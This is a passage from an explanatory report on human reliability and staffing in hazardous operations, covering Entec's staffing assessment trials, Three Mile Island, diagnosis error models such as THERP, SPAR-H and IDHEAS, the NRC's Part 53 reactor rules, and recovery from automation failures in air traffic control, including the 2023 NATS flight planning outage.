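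The suggested remedies were mostly technical, including an emergency stop in the control room and a "man down" alarm that would contact security if the operator did not acknowledge two audible warnings, after 15 and 30 seconds. The alternative was a dedicated outside operator. This second person would have been the stronger safeguard, because the "man down" alarm would not stop the leak. The finding made the problem the company's responsibility, whichever remedy it chose. Managers with a failed tree 1 on file would find it hard to blame an operator for missing a leak while loading a tanker.

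The assessment also found a problem that did not depend on the operator. A contractor who caused a leak might go to the control room to report it, find nobody there and start looking for the operator while the gas spread. Contractors were supposed to call security, and although two whom the assessors questioned knew this, the site decided to put up a notice.

### Ladders for the organisation

The trees test whether people could physically respond. Eleven ladders then grade the conditions that make a good response more likely, such as training, teamwork, control of fatigue and management of change. Each ladder runs from rung Z, poor practice, up to rung A, best practice, with a line marking the minimum acceptable level. The team starts at the bottom and stops at the first rung the site does not fully meet, even if it meets some of the higher ones.

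On the training ladder, a site at rung Z has no structured programme. A site with formal induction and regular refresher training is still below the acceptable line. To rise above the line, it needs an individual development plan for each operator. Regular practice in handling major accidents, on a simulator or in tabletop exercises, comes two rungs higher, so a site can be acceptable without it. Bridges, who wants operators to demonstrate their alarm responses in drills, would set the line higher.

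One ladder assesses whether operators are willing to act, which the sequence of detect, diagnose and act leaves out. Brabazon and Conlin had heard of operators who were reluctant to start an emergency shutdown because of the lost product, or to burn off gas in a flare because they might be reprimanded for exceeding environmental limits. A site reaches the acceptable level only if operators do not fear a reprimand for a costly shutdown that they felt was justified but that turns out to be unnecessary. At the gas site, one operator knew that cutting off some customers without enough notice could cost several million pounds. Another said that cost would not matter in an emergency.

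Assessing the gas site on the ladder for roles and responsibilities revealed a disagreement about who would be in charge in an emergency. The site's emergency plan gave control to the lead operator until the operations manager arrived. The operators believed that whoever was at the console would have to take control, and worried that this might be an inexperienced colleague who would have to answer for it afterwards. The site still scored well on this ladder, although responsibilities were clear only on paper.

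### What the trials found

Entec tried the method at two companies, in three operating areas:

| Operating area | Scenarios passed | Ladders below the acceptable line |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant, three operators on shift | 15 of 15 | 0 of 11 |
| Batch plant, one operator on shift | 0 of 2 | 6 of 11 |
| Two continuous units, at the same site as the batch plant | 5 of 5 | 6 of 11 |

The third area shows why the method needs both parts. In one scenario, every screen in the control room went blank. The area passed this scenario because it had a procedure for shutting the plant down without screens. But neither the operator nor the safety adviser knew of anyone who had ever done this, and the area fell short on some of the ladders, including training.

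At the batch plant, the trees mostly confirmed a recent hazard study's findings about lone working. This supports the method's accuracy, but it also means that the contractor problem was the main new discovery there. The site's safety adviser said that, compared with a recent corporate audit, the assessment "got inside people's heads". Current control room operators were essential to the assessment, because even people who had done the job a few years earlier felt too far removed from it to answer the questions in the trees.

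Brabazon and Conlin concluded that the method was resistant to manipulation, but their own trials give reason to doubt this. To be acceptable on the health ladder, a site had to monitor operators' health for signs of long-term fatigue. Management at the gas site said that it did not do this. The assessors rated the site acceptable anyway, because operators could report problems, had an annual health check and worked shifts that managers reviewed every week. One operator there reported feeling sleepy on every night shift. The assessors' reasoning may have been sensible, but it shows how a team can justify passing a site that does not meet a rung's stated requirement.

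The trials were also short, each lasting four days and covering only a sample of scenarios. At an industry seminar, one participant called the method "very subjective and dependent on the auditor" and asked for a scoring system. Brabazon and Conlin had deliberately left one out because a good score in one area could hide a poor one in another. That was the right decision for a method meant to find weak points, and a score would not have made the underlying judgements less subjective.

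Operators in the trials took 5 to 30 minutes to work through the trees for a scenario, but experience showed that the method needs more time, and the Energy Institute allows about two hours, including the discussion. A full assessment with ten scenarios takes at least five days. The Energy Institute wants at least three operators on the team and a facilitator who is not closely involved in the issues, and it warns that operators must be able to speak without fear of a bad reaction from managers. These precautions matter because the company is assessing itself, often while planning to cut staff.

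HSE's *Human factors* page on staffing lists the report as essential guidance for assessing staffing levels before and after a change. The report focuses on emergencies, but a team that could handle a gas leak may still be too small for its everyday work. *Safe staffing levels* (Wright and King, 2021) describes newer Energy Institute guidance that also covers normal operations.

### When the plant is automated

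The Energy Institute's guide requires a company to prove any claim that it needs fewer operators because automatic systems will deal with any accident. In tree 6, if nobody would carry out the recovery, the company must demonstrate that the automatic system can handle every possible scenario. If it cannot, the team has to consider how an operator would detect, diagnose and respond to a failure of the automation. Similarly, in tree 1, the company may disregard how an alarm would reach an absent operator only if it can show that the automatic system will always respond. The Energy Institute expects that most companies will be unable to show this with certainty.

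This is a stricter test than the gas site faced in Entec's trials, where the assessors accepted an automatic trip as the backup for a missed alarm. Voting and monthly tests make a trip more reliable but do not guarantee that it will work. Under the later guidance, the team would also have to consider what the operator would see and do if the trip failed.

The answer can change what a company asks of its operators. Suppose the company in the tank example relies on its trip at 98 percent and expects the operator to step in only if the trip fails. The level rises by half a percentage point a minute, which leaves four minutes before the tank overflows. The colleague in the field took five minutes to shut the valve, so the operator would be too late even if detection and diagnosis took no time. To be a useful backup, the operator has to respond to the alarm at 90 percent without waiting to see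 whether the trip works.

The guide is less convincing on diagnosis. It says automation is unlikely to affect tree 5, which covers calls for help, but its advice on the teamwork ladder lists control engineers among the support staff for automated systems and tells the team to consider the risk if they are delayed. An operator who needs a control engineer to explain a fault at 2:00 a.m. has the problem that tree 5 is meant to find.

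An employer running a hazardous plant must have reliable equipment and show that people can use it reliably, that enough competent people are available for every situation, and that they can stay competent. The Energy Institute calls this last requirement particularly complicated for highly reliable plants, where operators get little practice.

The guide also covers function allocation, the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines. It takes four options from an earlier HSE paper:

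1. Automate tasks that exceed human capabilities.
2. Automate tasks that people could do but that are long, repetitive or risky.
3. Give people tasks that require inference or flexibility.
4. Share tasks between people and machines, depending on the circumstances at the time.

Filling the tank fits the second option, and working out whether the gauge or the alarm is wrong fits the third. Closing the inlet fits the fourth, because the controller normally does it and a person takes over when the gauge sticks. The third option comes close to the practice Bainbridge criticised, which gives people whatever engineers cannot automate. The Energy Institute partly meets that objection by asking designers to check afterwards that people can cope with the resulting workload and complexity. It also says that predictable systems benefit from high levels of automation, while complex and unpredictable ones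 work better when operators have more control.

Finally, the guide adds a ladder for automated equipment. The lowest rung establishes whether the plant runs in automatic mode some of the time, and the other rungs below the acceptable level concern only the technology. To reach the acceptable level, a company must analyse how the system, including the people who run it, has performed and show that it is reliable and available enough. Higher rungs require attention to operators' performance and well-being during design and in later reviews, and the top rung requires continuous evaluation. A newly automated plant has no performance record to analyse, so its owner would struggle to reach the acceptable level when they are most likely to want to cut staff.

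## Nuclear control rooms: separating diagnosis errors from action errors

Process companies usually assign a single failure probability, such as 0.1, to an operator's whole response to an alarm, whereas nuclear engineers assign separate probabilities to diagnosis and action. Separating the two became more common after an accident in which the operators handled the controls competently but misunderstood what the plant was doing.

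### Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut down automatically within ten seconds. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

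According to the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, the operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the panel had gone out. The unlit light meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve.

The operators also had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank where a cushion of steam keeps the system under pressure. Their training taught them that a high level there meant plenty of water everywhere, and that they must never let the tank fill completely. But the open valve was at the top of the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the rest of the system emptied.

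Some instruments did point to the leak. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the operators were used to high temperature readings. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were out of sight behind the main panels. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

Emergency pumps started automatically after two minutes and began replacing the lost water. The operators saw the high pressuriser level, concluded that the system was too full, and cut the flow sharply, which would have been sensible if the system had been overfilled. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The operators switched them off to protect them, the last after about 100 minutes. The core then overheated, and about half of it melted. At 6:22 a.m. a supervisor who had just arrived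 for the next shift had a second valve closed behind the stuck one, which stopped the leak.

The crew also had to deal with a simpler error that morning. Somebody had left two valves shut in the backup feedwater lines. An operator noticed after eight minutes and opened them, and the commission judged that the delay had not significantly affected the outcome. The wrong diagnosis lasted far longer because it shaped how the operators interpreted new evidence.

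The commission found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. It also blamed their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency flow. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island. The operators were therefore causally responsible, but they shared that responsibility with people who had known about the problem.

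### A separate probability for diagnosis

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at tasks that matter to safety. Before 1979 it dealt mainly with slips, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position after maintenance. The standard method was THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. When Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published its full handbook in 1983, they included a separate model of diagnosis, in which the probability of failure depends on the time since a clear signal that something is wrong:

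| Time available for diagnosis | Probability that the crew fails to diagnose the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |
| About a day | 0.00001 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra ten minutes makes failure ten times less likely. These figures are for a single abnormal event handled by a whole control room crew, whose members can correct each other.

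The handbook lists action errors in separate tables, and their probabilities depend mostly on the equipment. An operator picks the wrong switch from a row of similar ones about three times in 1,000, but only about once in 1,000 if the switches are grouped by function. With 20 minutes for diagnosis and a row of similar switches, the crew's total failure probability is about 0.013, of which 0.01 comes from diagnosis and 0.003 from action. Grouping the switches by function would cut the total to 0.011, while allowing ten more minutes for diagnosis instead would cut it to 0.004.

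The diagnosis figures came from expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann gave them uncertainty bounds of a factor of ten in either direction at 20 minutes and a factor of 30 at an hour. The general pattern is plausible, but the table is not precise enough to support fine distinctions between designs.

### A SPAR-H calculation

THERP is slow to apply, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored SPAR-H, a quicker method for its own analysts. The analyst starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, multiplies each by up to eight performance shaping factors, and adds the results.

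Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, explain that the action figure covers simple errors in tasks such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting confusing instruments to merely deciding to act. It includes detection, so a crew that never notices an alarm has failed at diagnosis. They tell analysts to include both parts unless there is a good reason to leave one out, because people rarely act without thinking at all.

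Some of the main multipliers are:

| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough time | 10 | 10 |
| Ample time | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| High stress | 2 | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 | 5 |
| High complexity | 5 | 5 |
| Little training or experience | 10 | 3 |
| No procedure | 50 | 50 |
| Missing or misleading displays | 50 | 50 |

Boring and Blackman traced many of these values to THERP and the rest to expert judgement. The two methods are therefore not independent checks on each other.

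Suppose a relief valve sticks open and the crew has to close the valve behind it. An average crew needs 20 minutes to diagnose the problem and two minutes to act. Unexpected alarms put the crew under high stress, and all other conditions are normal. Whaley and colleagues recommend setting aside a normal amount of time for the action and giving the rest to diagnosis.

With 62 minutes available, diagnosis gets 60. That is three times what an average crew needs, so it counts as ample:

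*diagnosis: 0.01 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.0002*

*action: 0.001 × 1 × 2 = 0.002*

*total: 0.0022, or about one failure in 450*

With only 15 minutes available, diagnosis gets 13, which is barely enough even for a fast crew:

*diagnosis: 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2*

*action: 0.001 × 1 × 2 = 0.002*

*total: 0.202, or about one failure in five*

Losing 47 minutes makes failure about 90 times as likely, and the whole increase comes from diagnosis. Clearer switch labels would barely help the crew with 15 minutes, which needs a better display or an automatic response.

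In the first result, action accounts for nine tenths of the total partly because of how the method splits the time, so the result is a weaker reason to spend money on the switches than it looks. If the analyst gave the action ten minutes instead of two, its multiplier would fall to 0.1 and the total to 0.0004, with no change to the plant or the crew. Whaley and colleagues similarly warn against overly precise time estimates, because a small change can push a task across a threshold and alter the result tenfold.

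They also warn against counting one difficulty twice. A complicated task takes longer, so an analyst could penalise it for both complexity and lack of time. The analyst should penalise only the main problem, unless each would cause trouble on its own.

The misleading light at Three Mile Island is a harder test. It multiplies the diagnosis figure by 50. For the crew with ample time, this gives 0.0002 × 50 = 0.01. For the crew with barely enough time, simple multiplication would give a probability of 10, so SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors:

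*(0.01 × 1,000) ÷ (0.01 × 999 + 1) = 0.91*

where 1,000 is the product of the multipliers for time, stress and displays. The second figure is believable. The first is less so, because the operators at Three Mile Island had well over an hour before the core overheated, and SPAR-H would have given them a 99 percent chance of a correct diagnosis. Rating their training as poor brings that down only to about 91 percent. One accident cannot disprove a probability, but the method assumes that extra time offsets a misleading display. Time is much less useful to people who think they already know what is wrong, and in this case it took someone new to the situation to close the valve.

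### Minimum times and finer stages

The American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-58.8 gives designers a rule for deciding whether to automate a response. It sets the minimum time that must pass before a safety analysis may count on an operator's action. The 1984 and 1994 editions set separate intervals for diagnosis and for carrying out the action. The diagnosis interval ranges from about 5 minutes for relatively common events to 20 minutes for the rarest and most severe, and each manipulation in the control room adds about a minute. The society revised the standard again in 2019.

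If a severe accident requires an operator to work three switches, the designer can count on that action only after a little over 20 minutes, even if every crew at the plant has done it in eight. If the core would be damaged after 15 minutes, the designer has to automate the response. This resembles Bainbridge's rule that processes which fail too quickly need automatic protection. The minimum time is deliberately pessimistic, and it limits only what the designer may assume, not how soon operators may act. At Three Mile Island, operators cut the emergency flow within five minutes.

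The NRC's newer method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), divides the operator's work more finely. The version for assessing events at plants models an action through five functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and interteam coordination. SPAR-H's "diagnosis" covers the first three. At Three Mile Island, the operators detected the falling pressure, misunderstood it, made a decision based on that misunderstanding and executed it without difficulty. Interteam coordination matters when, for example, a control room depends on a field crew to connect a portable pump.

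IDHEAS also treats time differently. Instead of choosing a multiplier, the analyst estimates how the time required varies between crews and calculates the chance that it exceeds the time available. Suppose crews need 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and have 20. If the times follow a normal curve, about 2 percent of crews will be too slow. If the standard deviation is 8, about 16 percent will be, although the average has not changed. The analyst then combines this figure with the probability that a crew with enough time makes a mistake. If that is 1 percent, the total for the more consistent crews is

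*1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.03*

This improves on SPAR-H because slow crews and mistaken crews need different remedies. It also requires the analyst to know the spread of crew times, not just the average.

### Procedures that do not wait for a diagnosis

In 1979, emergency procedures were mostly event-based. The crew identified the event, such as a broken steam pipe, and opened the procedure for it. If they misidentified the event, they opened the wrong procedure. After the Three Mile Island accident that year, the NRC required plants to develop symptom-based procedures, which operators could follow without first identifying the event.

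In the version that Westinghouse developed for its reactors, the crew starts with the same procedure after every emergency shutdown. They check that the chain reaction has stopped, that the turbine has shut down, that the safety equipment has power, and whether the emergency pumps are running or need to be. They do this before working through questions that point to a particular fault. Meanwhile, someone monitors six safety functions, including core cooling and the removal of heat through the steam generators. Each function has a short decision tree that ends in a colour. If core cooling turns red, the crew stops what it is doing and follows the instructions for restoring core cooling, regardless of what caused the loss.

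In one check of this kind, operators now compare the temperature of the reactor's water with its boiling point at the current pressure. If the margin is too small, they keep the emergency pumps running even when the pressuriser looks full. A crew following this rule at Three Mile Island could have protected the core by keeping it covered with water, even without discovering the stuck valve.

The crew then detects a problem, works out which safety function is threatened, and acts to protect it before looking for the underlying fault. In the SPAR-H example, an average crew needed 20 minutes to find the stuck valve but had only 15. If the crew can recognise within three minutes that the reactor is losing water, and start a pump in two more, it protects the core with ten minutes to spare. The crew still does some diagnosis before acting, but much less.

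Bainbridge accepted that operators might act before diagnosing a failure if their training had covered every category of failure. Symptom-based procedures make that condition easier to meet. Nobody can list every fault that might occur in a reactor, but the fuel can overheat or radioactive material can escape in only a few ways.

The approach still depends on instruments that correctly show the state of each function. Protecting the core also does not repair the fault. When a tube breaks inside a steam generator, for example, radioactive water leaks into the steam system, and the crew has to identify the damaged generator to stop the leak.

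Operators also continue to reason beyond what the procedures say. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied 38 simulator runs by crews from two plants. In several cases, crews' own understanding of the situation let them cope with something the procedures did not fully cover. A company that trained its operators only to follow steps would lose that ability. SPAR-H halves the diagnosis error probability for good symptom-based procedures but does not set it to zero, which seems about the right balance.

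### Predictions against real crews

The most direct test of these methods is the International HRA Empirical Study, which Forester and colleagues summarised in 2014. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through simulated accidents at the Halden research centre in Norway. Teams of analysts used different reliability methods to predict the results without seeing them.

In two scenarios, a steam generator tube broke and the crew had to identify and isolate the damaged generator. In the harder one, a steam pipe also broke, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a broken tube were missing. Later in that scenario, a relief valve leaked after the crew had tried to close it. For half the crews, the panel showed the leaking valve as closed, as at Three Mile Island.

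| Task | Deadline | Crews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the generator, normal readings | 20 minutes | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the generator, no radiation readings | 25 minutes | 7 of 14 |
| Shut off the leaking valve, panel shows "open" | 5 minutes | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off the leaking valve, panel shows "closed" | 5 minutes | 7 of 7 |

The last two rows are strong evidence for separating diagnosis from action. The crews had the same deadline and needed to take the same simple action, but a false indication changed the result from complete success to complete failure. Thirty years of better training had not eliminated the problem, at least when crews had only five minutes to respond.

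The second row shows that time-based tables can underestimate diagnosis failures. If isolating the generator takes five of the 25 minutes, 20 are left for diagnosis, for which THERP's table gives a failure probability of 0.01. Half of the 14 crews failed. The sample is small, but even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 0.23. THERP lets analysts use a higher value for unfamiliar events, but its upper limit at 20 minutes is 0.1, which is still too low. The crews had extra time but lacked the reading they would normally use to make the diagnosis.

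The analysts' predictions for a single task could differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and they tended to be too optimistic about the hardest tasks. In a later study on a US plant's simulator, more than one team applied the same method and their results also diverged, so part of the disagreement comes from the analysts' judgement. The methods were more useful when the analysts worked out in detail what the crew would see and how it might be misled. SPAR-H's figure of 0.91 for a misleading display and little time is close to what happened with the valve, but an analyst gets that figure only by anticipating the misleading display.

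Simulator studies cannot practically verify the lowest error probabilities. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error probability is below 0.001, SPAR-H's starting value for action errors, researchers would need almost 3,000 runs without a failure. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, which probably makes them quicker to notice it.

### Advanced reactors under Part 53

Some developers of new reactors want to avoid the problem by designing plants that stay safe whatever the operators do, for instance by removing heat through natural circulation instead of pumps. Cost is another motive, since labour makes up well over half of a typical nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs, according to an estimate cited in *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020).

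The United States now has licensing rules, known as Part 53, written with such plants in mind. The NRC announced them on 25 March 2026 as the first new reactor licensing framework in decades (NRC, 2026). They are optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*.

The rules divide plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facility needs people to help control an accident. A "self-reliant-mitigation" facility does not, and eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, in the government's online text of federal regulations, sets five criteria for it:

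- The plant meets its safety limits without human action to control an accident.
- The risk assessment confirms this for the events it analyses.
- No safety function depends on an action by a person.
- Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures do not create a need for manual operation.
- The analysis finds no important human action that the plant needs as an extra layer of defence.

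The fourth criterion addresses what happened at Three Mile Island, where the automatic pumps worked until the operators cut their flow. The developer has to show that a crew acting on a wrong diagnosis would not disable the plant's protection, rather than estimate how often crews will misdiagnose.

A self-reliant plant must still have operators. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* requires them to be able to understand plant data, evaluate emergency conditions, shut down the reactor, direct other staff, carry out the emergency plan and notify the authorities. Detection and diagnosis are therefore still part of their role, although the safety case does not depend on either. Their licence comes with the job and lapses under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of individual applicability* when they no longer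 hold a position that may involve the controls.

They also have considerable authority. In an emergency, a company may depart from its licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would clearly protect people as well. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* requires a senior operator, or a generally licensed operator at a self-reliant plant, to approve the departure first. This is a demanding decision for someone whose intervention the designers assumed would never be necessary. The provision makes sense only as protection against the designers being wrong, in which case the operator would face a fault that nobody had analysed.

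The automation conundrum may make it hard for that operator to notice the fault. In *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015) expect designers to maximise reliability anyway and to address this side effect through displays, training and the division of tasks.

Several requirements in Part 53 should help. Under eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, displays must directly show the state of important safety equipment, including whether relief valves are open or closed, so a light that shows only the command sent to a valve would not comply. Operators in both classes must be able to start a shutdown immediately from where they are. Every plant must also explain how operators can get help from someone with engineering expertise in situations their procedures and training do not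 cover.

Applicants must also state which safety functions they assign to people, to automation and to the physical properties of the plant. This should discourage the practice, which Bainbridge criticised, of giving operators whatever tasks are left over.

Part 53 sets no fixed crew size. The older rules require at least two senior operators and two operators on shift at a conventional plant with one operating reactor. Under Part 53, the company justifies its staffing through human factors analysis, according to NRC guidance. For a self-reliant plant, the staffing plan must provide enough operators to monitor the fuelled reactors continually and ensure that somebody is always responsible for the facility. This flexibility suits a small reactor that would not need a conventional crew, but it makes the quality of the analysis more important. The Halden results show that such analyses can be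 far from what crews do.

No reactor appeared to have a licence under Part 53 by early November 2026. The Danish developer Saltfoss said then that it expected to be the first, according to World Nuclear News' *Saltfoss targets US licensing for floating power plant* (2026), and that it intended to submit its regulatory engagement plan in early 2027. The NRC has also proposed separate rules, Part 57, which it says would let applicants include design features for operating a reactor from another site or autonomously.

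## Air traffic control: recovering when the automation fails

In a nuclear control room, one crew both protects the reactor and looks for the fault, but air traffic control centres split these jobs between two groups. Controllers keep aircraft safely apart, while engineers in the system control department monitor and repair the radar, radio and computers that controllers use. When that equipment fails, each group has to detect, diagnose and act.

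EUROCONTROL's Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT) covers both groups. Staff use it to predict how people would cope if a new system failed. Shorrock and Straeter (2004) describe the framework behind the tool in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*. They built the framework from published research and interviews with thirty air traffic staff.

### Before the recovery

RAFT starts with context, meaning any working conditions that affect a failure or the recovery from it. All four centres in the study had procedures for aircraft emergencies, but only two had procedures to help controllers when the centre's own systems failed. One centre told new controllers that a total loss of radar was impossible, so it did not train them for it. Controllers at another centre had often experienced one until a more reliable system arrived.

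Automation may fail because of a technical fault, a human error or an outside event such as a fire. In 1999 a routine test cut the power at an air traffic centre in Seattle for less than a second. The computers had to restart, and controllers waited between 45 and 75 minutes for their radar displays to return.

When describing the problem, RAFT separates the technical failure from the "functional disturbance" that controllers experience. If a radar computer breaks down and its duplicate takes over at once, controllers experience no disturbance, even though engineers have a failure to repair.

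Effects and exposure cover how badly a disturbance impairs the service, how long it lasts and how many aircraft it involves. One centre lost all radar for 100 seconds early in the morning without affecting the service. Another lost sixty communication lines for six to eight hours. Traffic was light, but controllers had always reached airports through speed-dial buttons and did not have the phone numbers to hand.

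### Detecting obvious and silent failures

Recovery begins with detection, which is easy when a function disappears. At one centre, a yellow cross covers the radar picture if it freezes. A radio failure may produce no warning, but the controller notices it when next trying to speak to a pilot.

False output that looks plausible is much harder to detect than missing output. Radar displays label each aircraft by matching a code from its transponder to a callsign. If the matching goes wrong, two aircraft can swap labels. The display still shows two aircraft with valid callsigns, so the controller has to notice a contradiction to detect the error. There may be no contradiction until the controller tells one aircraft to turn and sees the other appear to obey.

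In an experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, reviewed by Shorrock and Straeter, students watched a simulated radar display for two hours. They caught every case in which an aircraft's altitude changed to "XXX", but as time passed they missed more pairs of aircraft flying at the same altitude. Each altitude was normal on its own, so the students had to compare the two to see the problem. Shorrock and Straeter expected silent failures to make up a growing share of disturbances, because duplicate equipment was preventing total losses while additional software brought more errors.

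Most failures raise an alarm in system control as well as affecting the controllers' displays. Some are visible mainly or only to one group:

| Disturbance | What controllers see | What engineers see |
|---|---|---|
| Radar picture freezes | A yellow cross | An alarm |
| "Ghost" track | Two aircraft with the same label | No alarm |
| Wrong height readout | A height that may look plausible | Possibly an alarm |
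| Network clogged by error messages | Nothing, until workstations fail | One warning among many |

If only the controllers can see a problem, the engineers depend on the controllers' description of it. Controllers use different terms and know little about the equipment, so the engineers may misdiagnose the fault. The message can also take time to arrive. At one centre it officially went from the controller to a supervisor, then to a system manager and finally to a technician.

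If only engineers can see a fault, controllers may go on accepting traffic they will soon be unable to handle. At one centre, the clogged network in the table could have disabled forty adjacent workstations after a single warning to system control. The centre found and dealt with this weakness.

### Dividing diagnosis and action

RAFT gives the later stages two names each. Controllers interpret and mitigate, while engineers diagnose and correct.

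A controller's interpretation of a failure is usually brief and establishes which information is still reliable and which aircraft are affected. The controller does not need to know why a radar display has gone blank, for example. If labels are swapped, the controller can ask a pilot to transmit an identifying signal.

Engineers do need to know why the automation failed. They can study diagrams that show the state of each piece of equipment, or reload an earlier version of the software to see whether the fault persists. Diagnosis is much harder when several things fail at once, and people also tend to hold on to their first explanation and discount evidence against it. Shorrock and Straeter report that people are probably less likely to do this when they share the diagnosis, especially with someone independent who works elsewhere.

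Controllers can mitigate a disturbance by restricting incoming traffic, sharing a neighbour's display or doing the automated task by hand. Their knowledge of the traffic helps at first but soon goes out of date. When researchers simulated radar failures on two London sectors, controllers kept scanning the blank display as if the aircraft were still on it, and their awareness of aircraft positions became less accurate as the failure went on.

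Controllers need engineers to tell them which functions they have lost and how long the repair will take, because this determines how much traffic they can accept. Engineers need an exact account of the symptoms, and they have to agree with controllers when to switch equipment back on. After a failure of the main radio system, everyone in the control room has to switch back from the backup at the same time, or the two systems may interfere with each other.

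The last part of the framework is the outcome. Both groups check whether the recovery has worked, and it may have worked for one group but not the other. If it has failed and time remains, they return to diagnosis or try another response. A repair can also hide a fault instead of removing it. A controller at one centre complained that many reports of disturbances were closed with the comment "problem not found".

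### A flight data failure, step by step

At one centre, a national computer system sends flight plans to a local server, which distributes them to the controllers' workstations. Suppose someone cuts a cable on a busy afternoon and breaks the link between the national system and the server. The busy traffic is the context, the cut cable is the cause, and the broken link is the technical failure. The disturbance is that new flight plans stop arriving, the system has trouble matching callsigns to radar tracks, and controllers can no longer coordinate flights electronically. This affects every workstation, but the impact is minimal if the data returns within three minutes.

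Controllers detect the failure from a brown border and a short message on their displays. This is enough for them to start mitigating it while engineers work out whether the national system, the link or the server is at fault. The centre warns its neighbours, stops new traffic from entering and recalls all its staff to the control room. If the data has not returned after six minutes, the centre declares manual operations. Controllers then work in pairs, one directing aircraft while the other writes out flight details and coordinates with other sectors. Managers gradually let traffic back in, up to a level the pairs can handle.

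The six-minute limit is a sensible feature, because controllers can act without waiting for the engineers' diagnosis.

After the engineers restore the link, they have to refresh the whole system with current data. Returning to automatic operation is hard work for controllers, so managers may have to cut traffic a second time or wait until late at night to switch back, and the disruption can last hours longer than the fault.

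### Graceful degradation

In this example the centre loses capacity but keeps aircraft safe. Engineers call this graceful degradation, which means a faulty system keeps working at a reduced level instead of collapsing. In *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, a literature review from NASA's Ames Research Center, Edwards and Lee found that most research on the subject concentrated on technology and neglected the controllers.

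The main concern is a planned form of air traffic control in which aircraft follow precise routes agreed in advance and automated tools help controllers manage them with smaller safety buffers. If the tools fail, a controller may have to manually handle more aircraft than is safe without them.

Suppose a controller can manage 20 aircraft with automation and 12 without it, and the automation fails when there are 20 in the sector. Even if no more enter and one leaves every minute, it takes eight minutes to get down to 12, so some backup has to last that long. Smaller gaps between aircraft also leave less time to prevent a collision, and a controller who has only been supervising needs longer to take over.

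Edwards and Lee, in *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, asked 12 retired controllers in California what makes a problem manageable. The controllers distinguished expected problems from unexpected ones, and gradual problems from sudden ones. Supervisors can start planning for a forecast storm 24 hours ahead, whereas a radar failure leaves them almost no time to plan. Problems can also make each other worse, as when a communications link fails during a thunderstorm. This evidence comes from the controllers' recollections rather than measured recovery times, but it suggests that a centre which tests its backup procedures only in good weather will overestimate how well they work.

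### The British flight planning failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in one of the year's busiest periods, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of all flight plans for UK airspace. NATS, the company that runs air traffic control there, investigated the failure, and so did an independent panel for the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

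The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. To find where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, the software selected a waypoint with the code DVL. That code belongs to both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and the original plan referred to Devil's Lake. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. The designers had programmed the system to shut down in such cases, so that false data could not reach controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down. All this took about 20 seconds.

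The shutdown made obvious a failure that controllers might otherwise have missed. It protected them from false data but also cut off correct data about every other flight.

| Time | Event | Time since failure |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Processing stops and engineers receive alerts | 0:00 |
| 09:23 | Engineers inform the controllers' supervisors | 0:51 |
| 11:00 | First traffic restrictions take effect | 2:28 |
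| 12:39 | Engineers contact the manufacturer | 4:07 |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer has the faulty message isolated | 4:26 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 5:55 |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end | 9:31 |

The engineers detected the failure almost immediately, but diagnosis took nearly four and a half hours. It ended when they could isolate the message that had caused the failure, although nobody yet knew why it had done so.

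Engineers had set up a queue to hold back new messages and believed that no data was reaching the failed system. But the faulty message was already in a different queue, which resent it every time the two systems reconnected. NATS found that the mistaken belief led staff to rule out a single flight plan as the cause and look for more complex faults. As at Three Mile Island, people who joined late solved the problem. Here they also knew more, because the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, had supplied both systems and understood how they interacted.

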